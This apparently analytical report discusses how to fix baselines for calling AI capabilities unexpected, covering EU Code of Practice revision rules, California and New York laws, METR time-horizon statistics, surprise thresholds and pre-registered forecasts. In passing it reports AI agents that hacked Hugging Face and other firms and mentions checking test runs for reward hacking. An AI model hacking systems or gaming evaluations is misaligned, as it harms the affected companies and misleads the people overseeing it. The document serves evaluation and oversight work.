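### Freezing a baseline

Anyone who wants to call a capability unexpected should fix four things before making the comparison:

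- the copy of the card, with the date on which it was public
- the version of the safety framework that defines the card's terms
- the version of the model, with its settings and tools
- the date on which the developer first heard about the finding

It is easy to forget that a rating's meaning depends on the version of the framework used to assign it. OpenAI rated o1 Medium for persuasion, but its April 2025 framework has no Medium level and does not include persuasion among its three categories. Someone who read the o1 system card using the newer framework could not tell what OpenAI had meant. "Does not reach High" would also mean something different if OpenAI redefined High.

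The model version matters most when a finding comes from a live service. The researcher should repeat the test on the version the card describes. If the ability appears there too, the comparison with the card is fair. If it appears only in a later version, it probably came from an update that the launch card did not cover. Once the developer retires the old version, outsiders usually can't tell whether it had the ability.

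The last date in the list protects against the edit in the industrial-controller example. Researchers often tell the developer first and publish later, and developers have a legitimate reason to ask for this when a finding could help attackers. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers that sign it to have a public procedure for such reports, under which they can normally delay an outside evaluator's publication by no more than 30 business days. That still leaves about six weeks in which to revise a card, so the comparison should use the last copy from before the developer heard of the finding.

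The launch copy still matters because it shows whether the developer expected the ability when it decided to release the model. An honest update to the card three months later may show that the developer had since come to expect it. Both documents can be accurate, and people who argue about whether something was "known" often have different dates in mind. Drug regulators have formal rules about which dated version of a document applies, but AI developers mostly decide this for themselves.

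Preserving a copy takes almost no effort. An outsider can save the file on release day, deposit it with a public web archive and publish its checksum, a short string of characters that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. A developer can do better by numbering each version, keeping old versions online and printing the old figure beside the new one whenever it makes a correction.

### What developers must revise under the EU Code

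The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with those duties. Signatories write a framework, which must include estimates of when their models will reach the next level of risk. For each model, they also give the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which is usually a different document from the public system card.

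Under Measure 4.1, a signatory defines measurable tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for what its tests may have missed. The margin must account for improvements after the assessment, safeguards that people bypass, under-elicitation, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".

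To set a margin, a developer has to estimate how far its own tests understate what the model can do. As an invented example, suppose a tier begins at 12 simulated networks out of 20, the model gets through six, and the developer allows for three more with better elicitation. If outsiders then get the model through eight, the result is above the developer's score but within its margin. If they get it through 11, the model is still below the tier, but the developer's estimate was too low. The Code sets no minimum margin and requires only that it be "appropriate for the systemic risk".

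The phrase about historical accuracy gives developers a reason to keep old baselines. If further comparisons like METR's with the older Claude model confirmed that Anthropic's tests tend to underestimate capabilities, Anthropic should leave a larger margin next time. Nobody can measure how accurate past estimates were if developers overwrite them.

Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report must justify in detail why the risk is acceptable, including the size of the safety margin, and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Reed and colleagues scored three public reports, all published before the final Code, and none had such a list. If a signatory writes this list carefully, the AI Office will have information that outsiders lacked for GPT-5.2-Codex.

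Measure 7.6 covers revision. A signatory has to update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification. The examples include:

- one of the conditions listed under Measure 7.2 has come true
- the model's abilities have changed, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer
- people are using the model in materially different ways, or building it into different systems
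- the model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or near miss
- new evidence or better test methods suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate

The last example matters most for unexpected capabilities. If outsiders find a dangerous ability in an unchanged model, that finding can oblige the developer to revise the report. This is sensible for safety, since a regulator needs current information, but the ability then becomes part of the new baseline and no longer looks unexpected. The Code deals with this by requiring every update to carry a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the signatory changed the report.

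The deadlines are loose. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish updating the document before releasing the change. For other triggers, the update should take a "reasonable amount of time". The developer then has five business days to give the AI Office the new version, starting only once it has approved that version internally.

Signatories also have to provide an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. They can skip this if the model's abilities have not changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model under the Code's criteria. Because the first exemption depends on whether the model itself has changed, a developer that found its unchanged model was much better at hacking than it had thought could arguably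 skip the six-monthly update, although it would still need to consider the last trigger in the list. Once a developer has a more capable model on the market, the six-monthly duty ends for the older one and only the triggers remain.

If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days after release. Until then it has to provide an interim version with the justification, the conditions and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The interim version can leave out the evaluation results, so a full report finished three weeks after release could reflect what users had discovered by then. For findings from that period, the interim version is the safer baseline.

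### Why the AI Office and the public may hold different baselines

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, but the public may receive much less. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards, and signatories can leave out commercially sensitive details and anything whose publication would weaken their safeguards. They need not publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

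The full report has to contain much of what was missing in the previous section. It includes all relevant evaluation results, how the testers elicited them, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and comparisons with human baselines where these apply. The developer also has to describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ in ability. This description is close to a written statement of what the developer expects, but the Code doesn't require the developer to publish it.

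The two audiences could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same finding. For example, a developer might publish a one-line summary saying that its model is below the company's cybersecurity tier, but add in the Model Report that better tools would probably bring the model into that tier within four months. If a security firm did this in month three, the public would think the developer's assurance had been wrong, while the AI Office would see that the Model Report had predicted the result.

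The reverse would be worse. The public summary might describe the model's hacking abilities only as "strong", while the Model Report puts a firm limit on them. A researcher who gets the model to exceed that limit has shown that the developer misjudged it, but only the developer and the AI Office can know this. Signatories submit these reports under the AI Act's confidentiality rules, so the Office may not be free to correct the public impression.

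I think the AI Office could remove most of this problem with a short public statement saying whether a finding fell inside or outside the developer's stated expectations, without publishing those expectations. The Office would need the version of the report from before the finding, which it should have, because signatories send it every update. Signatories also have to keep the technical documentation for at least ten years after putting a model on the market, although the Code doesn't specify whether this includes every superseded version.

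### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies on public documents and has been in force since January 2026. Section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

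The advantage of a transparency report over a Model Report as a baseline is that everyone can read it on release day. But the Act doesn't require a developer to revise it when somebody discovers a new ability in an unmodified model. It doesn't require a changelog either, so a developer that voluntarily edits its card needn't mark the change, as long as it doesn't break the Act's separate ban on false or misleading statements.

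The developer also helps decide what counts as a substantial modification, because its published framework has to explain how it makes that judgment. A developer could give a model better tools every month and conclude each time that the change was too small to require a new report. After a year, the original report might describe a noticeably weaker product than the one in use.

SB 53 has stricter rules for the framework. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so readers will at least know when the meaning of a threshold has changed.

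| Document | Who can read it | When the developer must revise it | Record of earlier versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Model Report | The AI Office | When something materially undermines the safety justification, and every six months for top models, with exceptions | Version number, date and changelog; the AI Office receives each update |
| EU public summary | Anyone, where publication is necessary | When the Model Report changes, where publication is necessary | No separate rule |
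| California transparency report | Anyone | For a new or substantially modified model | No changelog required; the developer keeps redacted information for five years |
| California framework | Anyone | After a material change, with a review at least yearly | Published justification for each material change |

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. For a baseline, readers need both a framework and a dated statement about the particular model.

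### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU duties on 2 August 2026, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026). It can now demand information or access to a model, require safeguards, order a model off the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission says it still prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and use its formal powers only if these are not sufficient.

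The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI means general-purpose AI) by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers evaluating models and reducing their risks. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

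According to a press report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission contacted OpenAI and Anthropic again in November about recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, how they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month. These would concern AI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and three other firms.

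The question about changed risk assessments is closely related to Measure 7.6, which lists a serious incident among the grounds for updating a Model Report. If the companies updated their reports, the AI Office should be able to compare what they expected before the incidents with what they wrote afterwards. But none of these reported steps directly concerns an overdue update or a missing public summary, and the Commission may be handling such matters in the private dialogues.

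The Office may not be able to check what it receives. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written before enforcement began, describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small, and cites Pour Demain's recommendation to expand supervision of general-purpose models to at least 160 staff by 2030.

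An implementing regulation in force since 10 August, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces, includes rules on access to the Commission's file and on protecting confidential information. In a formal case, the Commission could therefore fine a developer over a Model Report that outside researchers never get to read.

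## Using stated uncertainty ranges to define surprise

A reader who has the right copy of a document still has to decide how far a finding must depart from it to count as unexpected. METR had no rule for this when it placed o3 above its trend. One possible rule is to call a finding surprising if its probability, under a distribution the developer stated beforehand, falls below a threshold that was also set in advance.

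A distribution assigns a probability to every possible result. Developers rarely publish one, but readers can often approximate one from a range with a stated confidence, such as a 95% interval.

### Tail probability and surprisal

For a measured quantity, the probability of the exact result is useless, because it is tiny whatever the result is. Nobody would have bet on a time horizon of 600 minutes rather than 601. The useful number is the probability of a result at least as high as the one found, which statisticians call a one-sided tail probability. If X is the quantity, x the finding and P the distribution stated beforehand, the finding is surprising when

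P(X ≥ x) < α

where α is the threshold, for example 5%. The rule covers only the upper side because a model that proves weaker than its developer thought poses no new danger.

Surprisal is the same information on a logarithmic scale. It is minus the logarithm of the probability, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, a 5% event 4.3 bits and a 1% event 6.6 bits. Surprisal is useful because it distinguishes between results that a threshold would group together. Tail probabilities of 4.9% and 0.001% both fall below 5%, but their surprisals are 4.4 and 16.6 bits, and the second finding should worry the developer far more.

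The right threshold depends on the consequences of calling a result a surprise. If the developer only has to rerun some tests, 10% may be sensible, while 1% may suit a rule that takes the model off the market. Setting the threshold before the result is known matters more than its exact level. Otherwise, if a finding has a tail probability of 8%, a critic will pick 10% to count it as a surprise and the developer will pick 5% to avoid that.

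### How METR estimates a time horizon

Time horizons are a good way to try out the rule because METR publishes a range with each estimate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

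METR connects the AI model to a scaffold, adjusts the setup on a small separate set of tasks, and makes six independent runs on each task in the main set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking.

Next, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes, a reflects the model's ability, and b reflects how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The left side is zero at p = 50%, so the 50% time horizon is the task length at which log₂ t = a/b.

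METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two figures give a curve with b of about 0.41, so each doubling of task length cuts the model's odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about a third. The curve is so shallow that if Opus 4.5 had succeeded on 60% of 289-minute tasks instead of 50%, with the same slope, its horizon would have been twice as long.

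The shallow curve also means that a model can solve a 10-hour task without having a 10-hour time horizon. Under METR's fitted curve, Opus 4.5 had about a 39% chance of completing a typical 10-hour task from the suite, so a recording of it completing one would not have been surprising.

METR calculates its range by bootstrapping, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular sample. METR randomly draws task families (groups of related tasks), tasks and runs from the existing data, with repeats allowed, and fits the curve again. It does this many times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the interval. For Opus 4.5, the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

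Redrawing the tasks as well as the runs is important because repeated runs at one task mostly have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent, a model would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of its tasks. In METR's data the figure is 83%. METR therefore learns much less from six runs at one task than from one run at each of six tasks.

### Why a confidence interval is not a prediction

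METR's interval shows roughly how much the estimate could have changed if METR had drawn other tasks and runs of the same kind and analysed them in the same way. Judging surprise requires a prediction interval, which is a range for what other people are likely to find using their own tools and months of extra time. That range has to allow for everything that could make the later result differ from the first.

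The later result also has measurement error. If two independent measurements each have error bars of a factor of two in either direction, the ratio between them has error bars of a factor of about 2.7. Testing both models on the same tasks narrows the error bars on the ratio, because a task suite that happens to suit one model tends to suit others.

METR's calculation also treats some uncertain quantities as known, including how long tasks take people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis published in November, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, found that the intervals widen by a modest 14% once they include this uncertainty. But if METR's human times were all off by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by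 28% to 47%. The doubling time hardly changed in any version of the analysis, so these errors matter much more for a claim about one model than for the trend.

METR's intervals also depend on the assumed shape of the curve. Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Their curves predicted success on held-out tasks better than the usual one. For some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, their estimate from the same data fell outside METR's 95% interval.

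The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks and software. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and moved to a new testing system (METR, 2026). GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, which was within its old interval. One version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, just below its old lower bound of 4.0. On the old tasks alone, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with the old system and 78 with the new one.

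None of this covers better elicitation after release, and opinions differ on how much that adds. METR found no significant difference between its own scaffolds and Claude Code or Codex, the coding tools made by Anthropic and OpenAI. But METR scored an older Claude model more than twice as high on AI research tasks as Anthropic did. Whatever the size of the effect, it mostly raises scores, so a prediction interval should be centred higher as well as wider.

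A prediction also has to be about the same quantity as the finding. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons derived from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A range for tidy, automatically graded tasks is therefore no basis for calling a model's success or failure at ordinary office work surprising.

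Few people publish prediction intervals for AI capabilities. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered this forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

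If Cotra's forecast is log-normal, its 95% range is about 8 to 79 hours, which is narrower in relative terms than METR's interval for Opus 4.6. A forecast about a model that doesn't exist yet should normally be less certain than a measurement of one that METR has just tested, so either Cotra was overconfident or METR's interval was wider than anyone's real uncertainty. METR had too few long tasks, so the second is at least part of the explanation.

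### A 10-hour finding about Claude Opus 4.5

Suppose that, soon after METR published its estimate for Opus 4.5, another team had measured a 50% horizon of 10 hours. The rule is easier to apply with logarithms, because errors in time horizons tend to be multiplicative, so an estimate is as likely to be half the true value as double it.

The finding is 600 minutes and the estimate is 289 minutes, a difference of 0.73 in natural logarithms. The top of METR's 95% interval, 1,225 minutes, is 1.44 above the estimate on the same scale. In a normal distribution, the top of a 95% interval is 1.96 standard deviations above the middle, so one standard deviation is 1.44/1.96, or 0.74. The finding is therefore about 1.0 standard deviation (0.73/0.74) above the estimate. The probability of a result at least this high is about 16%, so the finding is not a surprise at a 5% threshold.

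But there are good reasons to use a narrower range. In a note on the limits of its method, METR writes that its error bars have historically been a factor of about two in each direction, and that they were wider for Opus 4.5 because the model was nearing the top of the test. With a factor of two, one standard deviation is 0.69/1.96, or 0.35. The same finding is then about 2.1 standard deviations above the estimate, with a tail probability of about 2%, which makes it a surprise.

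| Range for Opus 4.5 | Standard deviations above the estimate | Tail probability | Surprisal | Surprise at 5%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's first interval, 289 minutes (109 to 1,225) | 1.0 | 16% | 2.6 bits | No |
| METR's January 2026 interval, 320 minutes (170 to 729) | 1.5 | 7% | 3.9 bits | No |
| 289 minutes, give or take a factor of two | 2.1 | 2% | 5.7 bits | Yes |
| The same, plus an invented allowance for better elicitation | 1.2 | 11% | 3.2 bits | No |

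The January interval comes from METR's larger suite and applies only to findings made after its publication. The last row turns the factor-of-two range into a rough prediction. It assumes the developer expected users to multiply the horizon by 1.3 within six months, with a 95% range from almost no gain to about 1.7 times. This raises the centre by 0.26 on the log scale and adds a second error with a standard deviation of 0.15. The variances of independent errors add, so the total standard deviation becomes 0.38. Including a reasonable forecast of better elicitation is enough to make a result that would otherwise count as a surprise fall within the expected range.

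The normal shape is an assumption in every row, and METR's numbers don't fit it well. On the log scale, the top of the first interval is 1.44 above the estimate and the bottom is 0.98 below it, so the distribution is still lopsided. The 16% in the first row could be several points too high or too low. METR publishes its analysis code and data, so anyone could rerun the bootstrap and count how many of the redrawn horizons exceed 10 hours.

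When METR published the estimate, it wrote that the high upper bound did not reflect Opus 4.5's actual abilities, because the suite had too few long tasks to set a confident upper limit. Having used the model and looked at other benchmarks, METR would have been surprised by a true horizon above 20 hours. The interval already gave this less than a 3% chance, so it would have been surprising both by METR's judgment and by the interval. METR evidently also thought 15 hours less likely than the interval implied, but it gave no figures for horizons below 20 hours, so we can't tell whether 10 hours would have surprised it.

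A later METR statement has a similar gap. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. This range is better than a bootstrap interval because it is a judgement about the real quantity, but METR didn't attach a probability to it, so we can't tell how surprising a value outside it would be. If the range was meant to cover 95% of the possibilities, the chance of a true figure of 3.5 or higher would be about 0.3%. If it was meant to cover about two thirds, the chance would be about 8%.

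### Wide ranges absorb almost any finding

When a range is very wide, the rule counts few findings as surprising. METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Under the same normal assumption, only a finding above about 50 hours, more than four times the estimate, would have a tail probability below 5%. METR's January analysis estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a finding could place Opus 4.6 more than eight months of progress above its measured level and still count as expected.

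METR's interval was wide because the uncertainty was real. A developer could also widen a range on purpose, and scoring rules that penalise needless width are one remedy. But even an honest range can be so wide that "expected" becomes a weak defence. If a developer can't distinguish a 6-hour model from a 60-hour model, "expected" means only that the developer had not ruled the ability out. The verdict should therefore include the width of the range, as in "unsurprising, given a range with a factor of twelve between top and bottom".

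### Results at the top of a test

A test is saturated when a model succeeds on nearly everything in it. Such a test can put a lower bound on the model's ability, but it can't show how far above that bound the model is. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the useful range a few months later. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, so solving one more of them raises a model's success rate in that group by 20 percentage points. METR called measurements in this range unstable and stopped giving precise figures above 16 hours.

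Applying the Opus 4.5 calculation to 16 and 55 would be a mistake, because the 16-hour estimate is a lower limit and the 55-hour upper bound depends on very few tasks. The calculation would give a 40-hour finding a seemingly exact tail probability of about 7%, but "at least 16 hours" is compatible with both 40 hours and 400.

METR had the same problem with the next model, Claude Mythos 5, even though it was looking for a quick upper bound. In June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, and METR concluded that it could not set an upper bound with these tasks. It did report that the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. That is more useful for judging surprise than the test result, because a trend with a spread around it can be turned into a distribution.

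Harder tasks are the obvious fix. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's latest results. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes new tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Tests like these leave plenty of room to measure further improvement.

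The new long tasks also add uncertainty. In the January suite, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and timing people on still longer tasks is slower and more expensive. Nguyen and Fithian add that the link between human time and AI difficulty may not stay the same for longer tasks. If it flattens out, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a model might seem to jump from one week to three after a small improvement.

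The level of the newest models is known only roughly. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, Astra is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast, which implied a 20% chance of a result at least that high. Under a 5% threshold the result is not a surprise, although Cotra had decided by March that she had underestimated progress. People tend to feel surprised well before a result reaches a 5% threshold, which is a good reason to agree on the threshold beforehand.

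A developer whose test is saturated can still state an upper limit if it presents the limit as a judgement. METR did this when it said it would be surprised by 20 hours for Opus 4.5. The developer would need to give a probability and its reasons, which might include staff experience with the model, results on other tests and the trend from earlier models. Outsiders could then dispute the judgement before release and check it afterwards.

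### Many findings at once

A 5% threshold means that a developer whose ranges are exactly right will still be surprised about one time in 20. If that developer's system card makes 20 independent claims, each with its own range, the chance of at least one surprise is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). For example, METR's January table gives both an old and a new horizon for seven models, and one model's new horizon fell outside its old interval. Even if each interval had only a 5% chance of missing, and the misses were independent, at least one of the seven would miss about 30% of the time.

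One way to limit false alarms is to divide the threshold by the number of claims, so that with 20 claims, a result counts as a surprise only at the 0.25% level instead of 5%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it also makes real surprises easy to miss. It is often better to count the surprises at the 5% level. If all 20 ranges are right and independent, four or more will occur less than 2% of the time, so four would be good evidence that the developer's ranges were too narrow.

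This calculation's main weakness is assuming that the ranges fail independently. If a company underestimates a model's general ability to plan, its ranges for hacking, research and laboratory work may all be too low, and one mistake may produce several surprises. The mistake is serious, but the surprises aren't separate pieces of evidence.

Selection is harder to correct for. Outside researchers try many things and publish the striking results. If 100 teams each test a different claim and every 95% range is right, about five teams will find a surprise, and the public will probably hear only about those five. A reader who sees one alarming result therefore needs to know how many claims people tested. Researchers could help by announcing which of a developer's claims they plan to test and reporting every outcome. The number of tests matters less for a very large surprise, because a tail probability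 of one in a million is still remarkable after 100 attempts.

### Abilities that a model either has or lacks

Many of the abilities that worry people are yes-or-no matters, such as whether a model can get through a given company's network without help. A range doesn't fit these, so the developer has to state a probability instead, and the rule then applies directly. If a company gives a 3% chance that somebody will show the ability within six months, and somebody does, the finding has a surprisal of 5.1 bits and is a surprise at the 5% level. If the company had said 30%, the surprisal would be 1.7 bits.

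Testers usually put such judgements in words. In November, METR (2026) wrote that it was uncertain whether Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but thought this unlikely. "Unlikely" could mean 30% or 3%, which lie on opposite sides of the threshold. METR is more careful than most organisations about describing its uncertainty, and it had limited information from Anthropic, so it may not have felt able to give a number. But a rough number with a warning would still be more useful, since anyone who later tests the claim will have to guess a number.

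A probability also needs a clearly defined event, with a deadline and the same details as any testable claim. Those details include the number of attempts, though this often matters less for a single task than one might expect. In METR's data, models either always succeed or always fail on most individual tasks.

The rule can't classify an ability that the developer never mentioned, because there is no stated probability to compare it with. A developer could partly fix this with one catch-all forecast, such as a 5% chance that within six months somebody will demonstrate a dangerous ability that the card doesn't list. One such discovery would then be a mild surprise. If the developer made the same forecast for ten models and unlisted dangerous abilities turned up in five of them, it would learn that its lists of dangerous abilities were too short.

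## Predictions registered before release as the standard

Nobody can calculate how probable a finding was unless somebody stated the probabilities beforehand, and the simplest way to get them is to ask. A registered prediction is a developer's dated forecast of a test result, stored where nobody can edit it. With one, readers don't have to infer the developer's expectations from the wording of a system card.

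### Asking developers to predict their own results

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a 2024 post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan proposed "prediction evaluations", which check whether a developer can predict the results of tests it hasn't run. A developer's tests cover only a small part of what users will try after release. If the developer can't predict those results, it probably can't predict how the model will behave in public, and its assurances deserve less trust.

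Chan's example is a regulator that has to approve risky models before release. The developer submits a model with its own test results, and the regulator builds a second set of tests with the same kind of task but more varied inputs. The developer's staff sit in a monitored room where they can't run the new tests. They read a detailed description of each test and predict, yes or no, whether the model will pass. The regulator then compares the predictions with the model's results. If the staff are right only about half the time, the regulator might ask for more testing, require closer monitoring after release, or block the release until they predict better.

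Getting half of the predictions right is a poor benchmark when most of the questions have the same answer. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports how well language models predicted whether scientific advances would occur. The models were right 43.5% to 52.6% of the time, while answering "no" to every question would have scored 57%.

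Chan's other suggested standard avoids this problem. It uses a control group of independent forecasters who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. A developer that predicts worse than this group probably doesn't understand how its test results carry over to new situations.

Chan also doubts that predictions are always worth making, since a developer unsure about its model could run more tests instead, and if the new results look safe, it may not matter that some were surprising. That objection is fair when the aim is to decide whether to release a model, but it is weaker when the aim is to settle later whether a finding was unexpected, because extra test results don't record what anyone expected. Chan's other worry is that everybody may predict equally badly, in which case the scores wouldn't distinguish a careful developer from a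 careless one.

### A protocol for one release

Chan's procedure measures how well a developer understands its model. Disputes about unexpected abilities are usually about what people outside the company manage to do months later, so the developer has to forecast that as well. A protocol covering both could run as follows, with illustrative numbers:

1. An outside body, such as a government AI institute, chooses 20 tests that cover the dangers in the developer's safety framework. For each test, it fixes the version, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring rule.
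2. The developer's evaluation team makes one set of forecasts, and a control group of outsiders makes another. Both get the same sheet of facts, including the scores of earlier models.
3. The developer's team may use anything it has learned from its own tests, but it may not run the 20 chosen tests on the new model until both groups have finished.
4. For each test, both groups give a 90% range for the official result and another for the best result anyone will demonstrate within six months of release. For an ability that a model either has or lacks, they give a probability.
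5. Both groups deposit their forecasts and reasons with the outside body, which dates them and allows no changes.
6. The outside body runs the tests, scores both groups and publishes the comparison.
7. An official result above the top of the developer's range counts as a surprise. So does an outside result above the top of the six-month range. If each range leaves 5% on either side, this is the probability rule with a 5% threshold.

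The third step is the easiest to cheat on, because a developer could secretly run the chosen tests and submit the results as forecasts. Chan suggests describing some tests only in general terms, or limiting the developer's access to the model, time and computing power. But the limits shouldn't be so strict that nobody could predict how even a well-understood model would perform.

An outside body runs the official tests because a developer that ran them itself could also adjust the results to fit its forecast. The six-month forecast gives further protection, since the developer doesn't control how hard outsiders will try.

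Some of the most important tests are too slow for this schedule. Trials that measure how much a model helps people do something harmful can take months, and new models come out much faster. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes training a statistical model on the trials of older AI systems, then using it to predict a new system's effect from cheap benchmark scores. The developer would repeat the human trial only as a spot check, or when the forecast crosses a threshold set in advance. The developer could add this forecast to the registry with the others.

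Where a forecaster registers predictions also matters. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) lists 11 predictions about models that were not yet released. One is that Claude Opus 4.8 will score between 6.8 and 8.2 on a measure of restraint in giving advice, and the researchers will count the prediction as false if the score is above 8.5 or below 6.5. A score of 8.3 would apparently be neither right nor wrong, and a registry should not allow such gaps. Corrected data later undermined the reasoning behind this forecast, but the researchers left it in place and noted the problem. They registered the list themselves rather than with a third party, so readers have to trust them to report every outcome.

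Public deposit has a drawback when the tests concern weapons, because even a forecast may reveal something useful to an attacker. A developer could publish only the forecast's checksum on release day and the text later. It would have to add a long random string to the file before computing the checksum. Otherwise, anyone could find the forecast by computing the checksum of every possible range, since there are only 5,050 ranges between two different whole numbers from 0 to 100.

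### Scoring a range

A forecaster who wants never to be wrong can give a range from 0 to 100, so the scoring rule has to make width costly. The interval score does this. For a range from *l* to *u*, it is

S = (u − l) + (2/α) × d

where *d* is how far the outcome falls outside the range (zero if it falls inside) and α is the probability that the range leaves out. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so every point outside adds 20 to the score. Lower scores are better.

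| Invented 90% range | Score if the outcome is 65 | Score if the outcome is 82 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 52 to 72 | 20 | 20 + 20 × 10 = 220 |
| 0 to 100 | 100 | 100 |

The narrow range does much better than the range from 0 to 100 when the outcome is 65 and much worse when it is 82. It does better for any outcome between 48 and 76, including outcomes almost four points outside the narrow range.

Forecasters do best under this rule by reporting their honest range. Raising the top of the range by one point adds one point to the score for certain, and takes 20 off if the result turns out to be higher. This is worth doing only if the forecaster believes there is more than a 5% chance of a higher result. So the forecaster should put the top exactly where that chance is 5%, and the same reasoning sets the bottom. Forecasters who make the range wider or narrower than this should expect a worse score,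 because of the extra width or the misses.

A regulator may care more about underestimates, because a model that is stronger than its developer predicted can do more harm than a weaker one. Chan warns that punishing underestimates more heavily could lead developers to inflate their forecasts. Under the interval score, if the regulator doubled the penalty for results above the range to 40 per point, a developer would do best to set the top of its range where the chance of a higher result is 2.5% instead of 5%. Because everybody would know this, they could still interpret the range correctly. The real danger is a penalty for underestimates with no penalty for width, since a developer could then forecast 100 on every test and never be blamed.

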